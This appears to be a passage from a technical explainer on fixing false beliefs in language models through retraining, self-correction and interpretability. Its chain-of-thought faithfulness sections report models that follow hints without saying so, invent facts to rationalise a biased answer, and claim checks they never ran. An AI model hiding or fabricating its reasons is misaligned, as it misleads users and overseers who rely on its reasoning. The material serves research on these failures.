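Niwa and colleagues tested the method on OLMo, Pythia and RedPajama, three models with about 7 billion weights each. They used questions from HotpotQA, which often require combining facts, and from two sets of multiple-choice science questions, SciQ and OpenBookQA. Each set had between 3,000 and 70,000 training questions, all of which had appeared with their answers in the models' original training data. The researchers applied the method to the questions a model had answered wrongly, then tested the model on 1,000 to 4,000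 others. The models answered these without first stating a premise, so any improvement had to come from the changed weights.

They compared this with two alternatives that use the same objective on different text. One suppresses only the wrong answer and reinforces the right one. The other suppresses training passages that seem to have influenced the wrong answer and reinforces passages that support the right one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the unseen questions.

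| Questions | Model | Before | Answers only | Training passages | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | OLMo | 42.9 | 39.6 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| HotpotQA | Pythia | 34.3 | 31.4 | 33.5 | 38.5 |
| HotpotQA | RedPajama | 36.5 | 34.1 | 35.6 | 38.5 |
| SciQ | OLMo | 68.9 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 71.4 |
| SciQ | Pythia | 57.3 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| SciQ | RedPajama | 48.6 | 44.2 | 47.8 | 52.6 |
| OpenBookQA | OLMo | 71.7 | 65.8 | 69.6 | 75.4 |
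| OpenBookQA | Pythia | 63.5 | 59.3 | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| OpenBookQA | RedPajama | 64.5 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 68.2 |

Correcting premises gave the best result in all nine cases, but it improved on the original models by only 2.0 to 4.2 points. The largest gains Niwa and colleagues report, 8.0 points on training questions and 9.6 on unseen ones, are over models trained on answers alone, which did worse than the original models on unseen questions. On the training questions, the largest gain over an original model was 3.6 points.

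The comparison with answers-only training is still the most informative part of the experiment. On HotpotQA, answers-only training corrected 92.6 percent of the training questions OLMo had got wrong, compared with 86.6 percent for premise training, but it lowered OLMo's accuracy on unseen questions from 42.9 to 39.6 percent. Learning to answer "no" when asked whether swallows have gills doesn't teach a model whether they have scales, whereas the premise that a swallow is a bird applies to both questions. Both methods used the same questions and correct answers, so extra practice with the questions cannot explain why only premise training helped on unseen ones.

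The premise training both suppressed false premises and reinforced true ones, and Niwa and colleagues report only the combined result, so it is hard to tell which part helped. Much of the gain could have come from adding a true explanation to each right answer. The choice of premise does seem to matter. When they instead used explanations that the model gave after answering, training sometimes corrected more of the original mistakes but gave lower overall accuracy.

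Suppressing training passages lowered accuracy on unseen questions in seven of the nine cases. A true passage can contribute to a wrong answer. When OLMo answered a question about camouflage in the Sahara with an Arctic falcon, the search for influential passages found a true statement, that deserts contain very little food. Suppressing it would not correct the model's belief about falcons.

### Noticing a mistake without losing the belief

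Retraining can also improve a model's answers by teaching it to check its work. The model could still write "swallows are fish" as its first guess, but then correct the mistake before continuing.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models that fail to correct an error lack the necessary knowledge or just don't use it. He placed the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and compared how often the model went on to reach the right answer:

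blind spot = 1 − P(correct | own error) / P(correct | user's error)

For example, a model that recovers from 80 percent of a user's errors but only 28 percent of its own has a blind spot of 0.65. The blind spot averaged 0.645 across 14 open models not trained as reasoning models. These models could correct the errors but usually didn't when the errors seemed to be their own.

Fine-tuning on 5,306 traces that contain corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 percent without any training. "Wait" contains no information about arithmetic, so it can only have prompted the models to use what they already knew. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In ordinary fine-tuning collections, the typical example contains no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning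 models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

The improvement applies mostly to inserted errors. When Tsui showed models their own naturally occurring mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. Some of the rest may have come from missing knowledge or false beliefs, and a habit of checking would not help with those.

LogicTrack, which checks reasoning steps with a logic solver, can produce training data from the model's real mistakes. Hu and colleagues assembled each example in this order:

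correct steps → flawed step → backtrack marker → corrected step → remaining steps

They fine-tuned three open models on about 6,000 of these examples. Averaged over eight sets of reasoning problems, the fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights answered 68 percent correctly. The original model answered about 57 percent correctly when it used the solver to check and redo its steps. A stricter score gives credit for a right answer in proportion to the share of steps the solver could verify. On this score, the original model got 32 percent alone and 47 percent with the solver, and the fine-tuned model got 39 percent. The fine-tuned model had therefore learned only part of what the solver does.

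A control experiment suggests that the mistakes in the examples were useful. On every set of problems, a Qwen model trained without the backtracking produced fewer steps that the solver could verify. But many of the problems supply their own premises, some with invented words, such as "Alex is a tumpus". A model has no stored beliefs about tumpuses that could interfere, so it can improve on these problems by reasoning better, without changing its beliefs about the world.

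This format could reinforce a false belief. The loss that Hu and colleagues describe covers the whole example, including the flawed step. Training on "swallows are fish", followed by a backtrack and "swallows are birds", thus makes the model more likely to write "swallows are fish". Engineers can avoid this by excluding the flawed step from the loss while keeping it in the text, so that the model learns to correct the mistake without learning to make it.

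*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models on pairs of alternatives, in two stages. In the first, the model learns to prefer a correct next step to an incorrect one. In the second, the trace already contains an incorrect step, and the model learns to prefer a correction to the continuation that ignores the error. For the second stage,

loss = −log σ(β[log(P(correction) / P₀(correction)) − log(P(continuation) / P₀(continuation))])

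P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. If training doubles the probability of the correction and halves the probability of the continuation, the value in square brackets rises from 0 to about 1.39, and the loss falls.

Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion weights, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.11 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.69 points on GSM8K. When GPT-4o supplied explanations of the errors for the training data, the gains were 1.36 and 0.87 points. Flagging more errors did not always improve accuracy. A Llama model trained with two earlier methods, LEMMA and S²R, flagged 50 and 55 percent of its incorrect steps but scored 48.5 and 48.7 percent on MATH, below the unmodified model's 50.4. With the new method, it flagged only 33 to 36 percent and scored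 51.0 to 51.7. The researchers suggest that the earlier methods led the model to make unnecessary corrections.

One example from their tests shows why mathematics is a favourable case. A cleaner has five days to clean 80 classrooms, at 15 minutes each, and the question is what percentage of an eight-hour day this takes on average. The retrained model first calculated 250 percent instead of the correct 50 percent, and identified its answer as impossible. It misidentified the faulty step, tried again, and eventually found that it had divided five days' work by one day's hours. An impossible percentage reveals a mistake, but the false belief that swallows are fish leads to ordinary-looking conclusions about gills and scales, which don't prompt the model to check its reasoning.

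An engineer can distinguish the two effects by counting how often the retrained model writes the false premise at all. Suppose the premise appeared in 40 of 100 traces before training. If it still appears in 40 but the model retracts it in 30 of them, the model has learned to correct the mistake after making it. If it appears in only two, the belief may have changed. Asking the model to answer immediately gives further evidence, because the model then can't retract the premise before answering.

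### Flawed traces that improve a model

Chandra and colleagues found that training on reasoning traces that end in wrong answers can make a model better, which suggests that retraining does more than replace false statements with true ones. They had a Gemma model with 27 billion weights solve training problems, kept the traces with wrong answers, and fine-tuned smaller models on them. On GSM8K, the 2-billion-weight Gemma model then scored 40 percent, compared with 38 percent after training on traces with right answers and 29 percent after training on human-written solutions. On MATH-500, it scored 19 percent with the wrong-answer traces, 23 percent with the right-answer traces and 17 percent with the human-written solutions.

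Part of the explanation is that a trace with a wrong answer may be mostly correct. Of ten such traces from the larger Gemma model, the researchers judged that six had only minor problems. When they instead used traces that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, the 2-billion-weight model's score on MATH-500 fell. It was 23 percent with none of these traces in the training data, 18 percent when they made up a quarter of it, 14 percent at half, 12 percent at three quarters and 8 percent when they made up all of it. Correctness also mattered more on Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target exactly. The same model scored 36 percent on it after training on right answers and 16 percent after training on wrong ones.

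A model can also recover from bad traces through later training. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted errors into GSM8K solutions in 360 ways, such as swapping multiplication for division, and carried the results through the rest of each trace. They fine-tuned copies of a model with 1 billion weights on these solutions and tested them on new problems, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Accuracy fell from 43.6 percent with clean solutions to an average of 13.8 percent when every solution was corrupted.

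They then applied reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions, and training raised the probability of those with the correct final answer relative to the others. Accuracy rose to about 60 percent however much of the earlier data they had corrupted. The worst version finished less than two percentage points below the one that started with clean solutions.

The fine-tuning still mattered, since reinforcement learning alone reached only 35.0 percent. But eight very short examples were enough, even with wrong arithmetic such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, the model fine-tuned on eight incorrect examples reached 69.3 percent, compared with 60.7 percent for the model fine-tuned on the full set of clean solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model how to lay out its reasoning, and that reinforcement learning taught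 it to reason correctly.

Given these results, a higher score after retraining on corrected traces is weak evidence that the corrections caused the gain. The model may have learned only a useful layout. To find out, an engineer can train a second copy on the same traces with the false premises left in. If both copies improve equally, the corrections did not contribute to the gain. The answers-only condition in Niwa and colleagues' experiment provides a similar comparison, but it removes the premises instead of leaving them uncorrected.

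False premises in training data may still be harmful. Misra and colleagues tested one small model on one set of problems, and the errors they inserted were mistakes in calculation or procedure. Reinforcement learning corrected these errors because each problem had a known answer, and the faulty reasoning usually led to a different one. It would also discourage the premise "swallows are fish" when the question is whether swallows have gills, because the premise leads to the wrong answer. But when the question is whether swallows lay eggs, the same premise leads to the right answer, so the model would be rewarded for using it.

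### Forgetting and reintroducing errors

Retraining can also introduce new errors. In Niwa and colleagues' experiment, it corrected 87 to 94 percent of the models' mistakes on the training questions, but it also caused them to miss 3.9 to 10.6 percent of the questions they had previously answered correctly. The smaller percentage can still offset much of the gain when a model is already accurate, because it applies to far more questions. Of every 1,000 HotpotQA training questions, OLMo had answered 931 correctly and 69 incorrectly. Retraining corrected about 60 of the mistakes and introduced about 36 new ones, a net gain of 24 correct answers.

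The balance becomes harder to maintain as a model improves. If a is the share of questions it answers correctly and f is the share of its mistakes that retraining corrects, accuracy rises only if the share of right answers it forgets is below

f(1 − a) / a

For OLMo, with a at 0.931 and f at 0.866, the limit is 6.4 percent. With the same f, the limit is below 0.9 percent for a model that is right 99 percent of the time. Engineers can add questions that the model already answers correctly to the training data, which usually reduces forgetting, but they also need to test the model on other subjects. Niwa and colleagues report results only for the three question sets, so their models may have lost abilities they did not test.

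Forgetting is easy to detect if the engineer has kept a list of questions the model used to get right. A more persistent problem arises when the model checks its own traces, because any false premise it misses goes back into the training data. Suppose 200 of 1,000 traces contain a false premise, and a self-check catches 68 percent of these and wrongly rejects a third of the others. Those are the rates Samanta and colleagues found for wrong and right answers. The model would then accept about 597 traces, and 64 of them would still contain a false premise, which is 11 percent, down from 20.

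If the model firmly believes the false premise, the check will catch far fewer of the traces that contain it. If it caught only 5 percent, 190 of the 200 would remain. The check would still reject a third of the sound traces, leaving about 533, so the share with the false premise would rise from 20 to 26 percent. The filtered training data would then be worse than the full set, and each round of the loop could strengthen the belief. Restarting each round from the original weights would prevent damage to the weights from accumulating, but the false premise could still return through the accepted traces.

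Using a stronger model as the checker helps only where its beliefs are more accurate than those of the model being corrected, and it can introduce its own errors. The paper on the two-stage method acknowledges this risk in the version that uses GPT-4o's explanations.

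## Whether written reasoning shows the knowledge a model used

The correct-and-retrain loop changes the sentences in a trace, so it works best if those sentences reflect how the model reached its answer. A model that writes "swallows are fish" and concludes that they have gills may have used that premise, or it may have reached the conclusion first and added the premise afterwards. Researchers call the second case post-hoc reasoning or rationalisation.

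### How researchers test faithfulness

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues say that a faithful trace must affect the answer (causal relevance) and mention everything important that influenced it (completeness). They consider a statement irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. They also require the reasoning to be correct, but that condition doesn't help an engineer looking for false beliefs, because the most useful trace for finding them has errors exactly where the model's computation does.

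Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether answers depend on traces. They used a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, sampled 100 traces per question, and altered the traces in four ways:

- They cut the trace after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. If the answer already matches the one from the full trace, the remaining sentences made no difference.
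- They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and had the model continue from there.
- They reworded the trace, in case the choice of words carried information that a human reader would miss.
- They replaced the trace with dots, in case the model benefits only from the extra processing that a longer text allows.

Rewording made little difference to accuracy, and dots gave no improvement over answering immediately. The effect of cutting the trace or inserting mistakes varied widely between sets of questions. In the table, a dependence score of 0 means the alteration never changed the answer, and higher scores mean it changed the answer more often.

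| Questions | Correct without a trace | Correct with a trace | Dependence, trace cut | Dependence, mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA, which consists of algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on the two sets of school science questions. A question about whether swallows have gills is much more like school science than algebra, so the trace would probably have little effect on the answer.

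Even so, the trace could show the engineer which belief to correct. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the model has reached its conclusion can still be faithful. The model might go from "swallow" to "fish" to "gills" internally and then write down the same steps. Changing the written premise would not change that answer, but the premise would still match the belief the model used.

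### Influences that the trace leaves out

To test completeness, researchers plant an influence and check whether the trace mentions it. They ask a question with and without a hint, such as a suggested answer, and look at the cases where the hint changed the model's choice:

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all changed answers

Barez and colleagues describe an early experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, but their written reasoning never mentioned it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave two reasoning models hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Barez and colleagues also describe a model that received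 a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4" and wrote a derivation with invented arithmetic that ended in 4.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this test to 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method and model family predicted them better than size did. The rates also depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

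A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the traces but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. The trace is therefore a better place for engineers to look for false premises than the explanation that accompanies the answer. According to Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, so outsiders often can't check them.

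These rates are a poor estimate of how often a trace leaves out a false belief. Unlike a false belief such as "swallows are fish", which is in the weights, a hint is in the prompt, and a model may be less likely to mention that it copied a suggestion than to state a fact it relied on. The kind of influence also affects how often a model acknowledges it. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

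Researchers can also insert the influence into the trace themselves. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes adding sentences such as an instruction to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning affected the answers, but the models did not disclose this. Asking a model why it gave an answer therefore can't replace reading its trace.

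### Facts invented to support an answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found rationalisation without planting anything. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", comparing things such as film release dates, book lengths and town locations. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. They sampled each model's answer to every question ten times.

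They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a wider tendency to answer yes, or no, to questions of that type. They then checked how often the model changed the facts it stated from one question to the other. The models date from 2024 and 2025. "Thinking" means the model wrote a long trace before its response.

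| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Share of these with altered facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76.2% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (no instruction training) | 3.25% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | 88.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 68.3% |
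| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% | 92.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking, up to 64,000 tokens | 0.25% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% | 100% |

The percentages in the last column mean little for the most faithful models because they are based on so few pairs. The 100 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the shorter thinking limit is based on only two pairs.

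In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always answered yes when asked whether the Indian film *Taal* came out later than another Indian film, *Puratchikkaaran*, and also when asked the reverse. It consistently dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but placed *Puratchikkaaran* before 1999 when answering the first question and after 1999 when answering the second. When the researchers asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model answered that it didn't know if thinking was turned off, and gave several dates between 1987 and 2013 if it was on.

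Suppose an engineer finds a trace that dates *Puratchikkaaran* to 1990, looks up the real date and retrains the model on a corrected trace. The model may learn when this film came out. But the date in the original trace wasn't a belief, because it changed with the question. The error came from a missing fact and a tendency to answer yes when asked whether one film came out later than another. Correcting the date would leave that tendency in place, and the model could still invent a date for the next film whose date it hasn't learned.

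Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that reversing a question might change which facts a model recalls, and those facts might then determine the answer. This can't explain the cases where the facts stay the same but the argument changes. For example, when asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their latitudes and answered no. When asked the reverse, it often answered no again, arguing that "south of" means nothing for places on different continents. For the typical model, such cases made up 18 percent of the unfaithful pairs, while 52 percent involved altered facts alone.

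Activations also suggest that the preference exists before the reasoning. In Llama 3.3, probes trained on activations from before any reasoning began accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how often the model answered yes to different types of question. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether changing those activations would change the answers.

The researchers chose obscure subjects, so the models often lacked the facts they needed. This fits a finding in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) that unfaithful reasoning is more likely when a model's belief is weak. A model that firmly believes swallows are fish is less likely to invent facts to support its answer. An engineer can distinguish a belief from an invented fact by asking whether swallows lay more eggs than swifts, then whether swifts lay more eggs than swallows. If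 the model gives a different number of eggs for the same bird each time, that number is probably not a belief.

### Right answers with invalid or meaningless traces

A trace can also contain an error that the model neither believes nor relies on. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then used 13 in the next step without comment.

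Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such errors in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only n = 1 works. But for larger n, the model tried only one set of numbers in its trace, with n = 2, and then claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every other case. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it identified the step as invalid. Retraining the model to believe that one failed example doesn't rule out the other cases would be pointless, because it already recognises this.

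Some experiments suggest that the content of a trace may hardly matter. Quanta Magazine reports that in 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University found that replacing a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not worsen its performance on a formal reasoning task. Models trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote invalid ones before reaching a correct solution. Kambhampati compares traces to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words barely matter. In another 2025 experiment, 30 to 60 percent of the steps that open reasoning models wrote for mathematics questions had minimal effect on the answer.

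A 2024 experiment at New York University found that a model could use strings of dots in place of readable reasoning, so a model can do useful computation while writing nothing meaningful. This doesn't mean ordinary models do so whenever they reason. Lanham and colleagues had earlier found no benefit from dots, possibly because their model's training had not prepared it for such text.

If irrelevant traces work as well as correct ones, as Kambhampati's results suggest, retraining a model on traces that say "birds" instead of "fish" may achieve nothing. However, those results came from formal puzzles, which depend on a procedure that a model can learn from the answers. The content did matter for the factual questions that Niwa and colleagues used, since training on premises worked better than training on answers alone. Researchers also told Quanta Magazine that findings from smaller open models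 may not apply to the newest commercial ones.

### When the text has to carry the computation

The strongest reason to trust written reasoning is that some problems take too many steps to solve without writing any down. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it writes the next token. It can do more by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back. The text is then part of the computation, so a mistake in it should affect the answer.

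This may be why the answers in Lanham and colleagues' tests depended most on the trace for algebra, where the model did badly without one. But answers to the logic questions also depended heavily on the trace, even though it raised accuracy by only one point. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models usually relied less on their traces, so a stronger model may be able to solve a problem without writing out the steps that a weaker model needs to write.

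Models trained to reason at length also do better on Arcuschin and colleagues' tests. Thinking reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of unfaithful pairs from 1.84 to 0.04 percent. On Putnam problems, the thinking models from all three developers tested took fewer illogical shortcuts. But raising the token limit to 64,000 increased Claude's rate of unfaithful pairs to 0.25 percent, partly because the model invented reasons for answers it had declined to give under the lower limit.

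### What a model can put into words

Even when a model reasons silently, an engineer might be able to get it to state its premises. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, investigates which of a model's internal contents it can report. The researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer, it uses

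J = average of ∂(final stream) / ∂(stream at this layer)

word scores = softmax(U · norm(J · h))

Here h is the residual stream at that layer, and the derivative shows how a small change there would affect the stream at the last layer, for the same token and later ones. U is the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The average covers a thousand varied texts, so the lens picks out words that the activation tends to produce across contexts.

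The researchers use the term "J-space" for what the lens detects. It typically holds about 25 active words at a time and accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations, so most of what a model computes lies outside it.

To test whether models reason with these contents, the researchers used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens detected "spider", although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, replacing the unstated step changed the answer to match 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

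A question about what swallows breathe with has the same structure. If a model silently uses "fish" as a step toward answering "gills", it probably represents "fish" in a form it could put into words, even if its trace omits it. The models can also take more than one silent step. Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, and the lens detected 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

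Other computations do not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked the model to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The model still used the fact that the text was in Spanish, but not through the representation it used to report that fact.

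Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each token had similarly selective effects. The strongest form of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge questions or sentiment classification. Removal also harmed performance on school mathematics problems less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers think the written steps held what the model would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space.

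The lens mainly detects concepts that have a single-token name, and detecting a concept doesn't show what the model believes about it. If the lens detects "fish" while a model reads about swallows, the model might be treating swallows as fish or just comparing the two. Telling a model to ignore a concept also made the lens more likely to detect it than not mentioning the concept.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model also behaved more ethically when nobody interrupted it, and removing the related words from the J-space largely reversed this improvement. If factual beliefs work the same way, training a model to say that swallows are birds could change what it concludes without writing out its reasoning, but the experiment tested only ethical behaviour.

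### Which false beliefs are likely to appear in a trace

A false belief is most likely to appear in written reasoning when a long task needs it as an intermediate step. For example, a month-long plan to care for an injured swallow requires decisions about housing, food and handling, and later decisions depend on earlier ones. A model that believes swallows are fish would probably mention a tank. Such tasks are therefore better for sampling than short questions about gills, which the model can answer without writing any premise.

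If the model uses the belief in only one or two unwritten steps, its written reasoning may not mention the belief, but asking the model to state every assumption could reveal it. The engineer would then need to check that the same belief appears when the question is reworded or reversed.

Correcting a firmly held belief within a trace can be hard, even when the belief is easy to find there. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that when a model's belief was strong, it mostly gave the same answer with or without written reasoning. Suppose a model believes that swallows are fish. Its trace may report that belief accurately, but the model would have answered that swallows breathe with gills even without the trace.

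Traces are least likely to reveal tendencies that a model never uses as a premise. These include the preference for answering yes to some types of question, and perhaps the assumption that Braun and colleagues found in a small model, which predicts "his" unless something in the text indicates a woman. A model can apply such an assumption while continuing a text, just as Sonnet 4.5 went on writing Spanish, without ever stating it in a form that someone could correct. To find it, an engineer has to compare the model's answers to paired questions, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

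## Using internal activations to check reasoning and retraining

An engineer with access to a model's weights can use software to record its activations while it writes and compare them with the text. This combines the two routes, because the engineer still corrects the model by retraining but uses its internals to look for errors and to check what the retraining changed.

### Turning a reasoning step into a graph

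In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta and the University of Edinburgh tried to detect wrong reasoning steps from the computation that produced them. They applied their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1.

CRV first replaces every MLP in the model with a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP but is easier to read. Researchers train it to give nearly the same output as the MLP for the same input, using a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at once:

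MLP output ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here a₁ is the activation of the first feature and d₁ is its write direction, the vector it adds to the output. Each of Zhao and colleagues' transcoders has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 most active at each token. Because so few are active at once, a feature is more likely than a neuron to correspond to one recognisable concept, such as multiplication.

The software then builds an attribution graph for each reasoning step. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most probable next tokens, and each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. For two features at the same token, the direct contribution, leaving aside the rescaling between layers, is

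contribution = a(d · e)

where a and d belong to the earlier feature and e is the direction that the later feature reads. If a is 2 and d · e is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 1 to the later one's input. The software works backwards from the next tokens and then drops the parts with the least influence on them. In a model that believes swallows are fish, the graph might lead from "swallow" through a feature for fish to "gills".

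A classifier made of many small decision trees then uses summary numbers, not the meanings of the features, to predict whether the step is right or wrong. These numbers include how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely the edges connect them.

### How well the graphs reveal errors

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on solutions to Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false), arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. They compared it with scores calculated from the model's output probabilities and with methods that use the model's activations without building a graph. The table gives each method's AUROC, the percentage chance that it ranks a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, where guessing would score 50.

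| Steps | Share that are wrong | Best method using output probabilities | Best method using activations directly | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 58.8 | 53.6 | 75.9 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.5 | 69.4 | 92.5 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.6 | 56.5 | 70.2 |

CRV performed best on all three, but none of the other methods analyzed the text, so the experiment doesn't show that activations reveal errors a careful reader would miss. A short program can check the arithmetic steps, and Zhao and colleagues used one to help label them.

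CRV also raises many false alarms. When set to catch 95 percent of wrong arithmetic steps, it flags 37 percent of the correct ones. If 120 of 10,000 steps were wrong, it would catch 114 of them and flag about 3,660 correct steps. On GSM8K, it flags 80 percent of correct steps at the same catch rate.

It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from the faulty step itself. The researchers normally built each graph at the last token of the step. When they built it at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being checked, the score fell on Boolean and arithmetic expressions but not on GSM8K word problems, where it was 70.3. On those problems, the classifier may partly be detecting difficult passages where a mistake is likely.

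A classifier trained on one kind of problem did much worse on the others, as these AUROC scores show.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

Training the classifier on arithmetic expressions barely helped it with word problems, even though those also require arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues did not test factual errors, and an engineer looking for false premises about animals would probably need labelled examples of them. Even with those examples, the classifier might miss a firmly held false belief, because the model's activations may look similar whether it retrieves a false fact or a true one.

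A person might get more information from the graph than the classifier does. If a trace includes the premise that swallows are fish but the graph has no path from a fish feature to "gills", that premise may not have affected the answer. Checking for such a path would test the trace's faithfulness without altering the trace, although a path could also be missing because the transcoders imitate the model poorly at that point.

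### Correcting a step by changing one feature

In one case, Zhao and colleagues used the graph to find a feature they could change. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, and got 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the numbers that contributed most to this result indicated an unusually active feature in a late layer. The researchers traced it to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and let the model continue from just before the mistake, it added 14 and 7 and got the right answer, 147.

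In a second case, the model took the minus sign in −(5 + (4 × 9)) to mean subtracting 41 from −1, and answered −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, and it answered −41.

These two examples show that changing one feature can redirect a step, but they don't show what caused the mistakes. A multiplication feature in the last layer is close to the output, so suppressing it may only have stopped the model from writing "Multiply", without correcting whatever led it to choose that operation. Both changes were also temporary and didn't alter the weights. Deleting the feature permanently would be a poor repair, since the model presumably needs it when multiplication is the right step.

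### When a model retracts a wrong answer

CRV depends on outside labels to define an error. Activations may also indicate whether the model itself treats what it has just written as wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) uses activations to study retraction, in which a model immediately acknowledges an error without being prompted to check.

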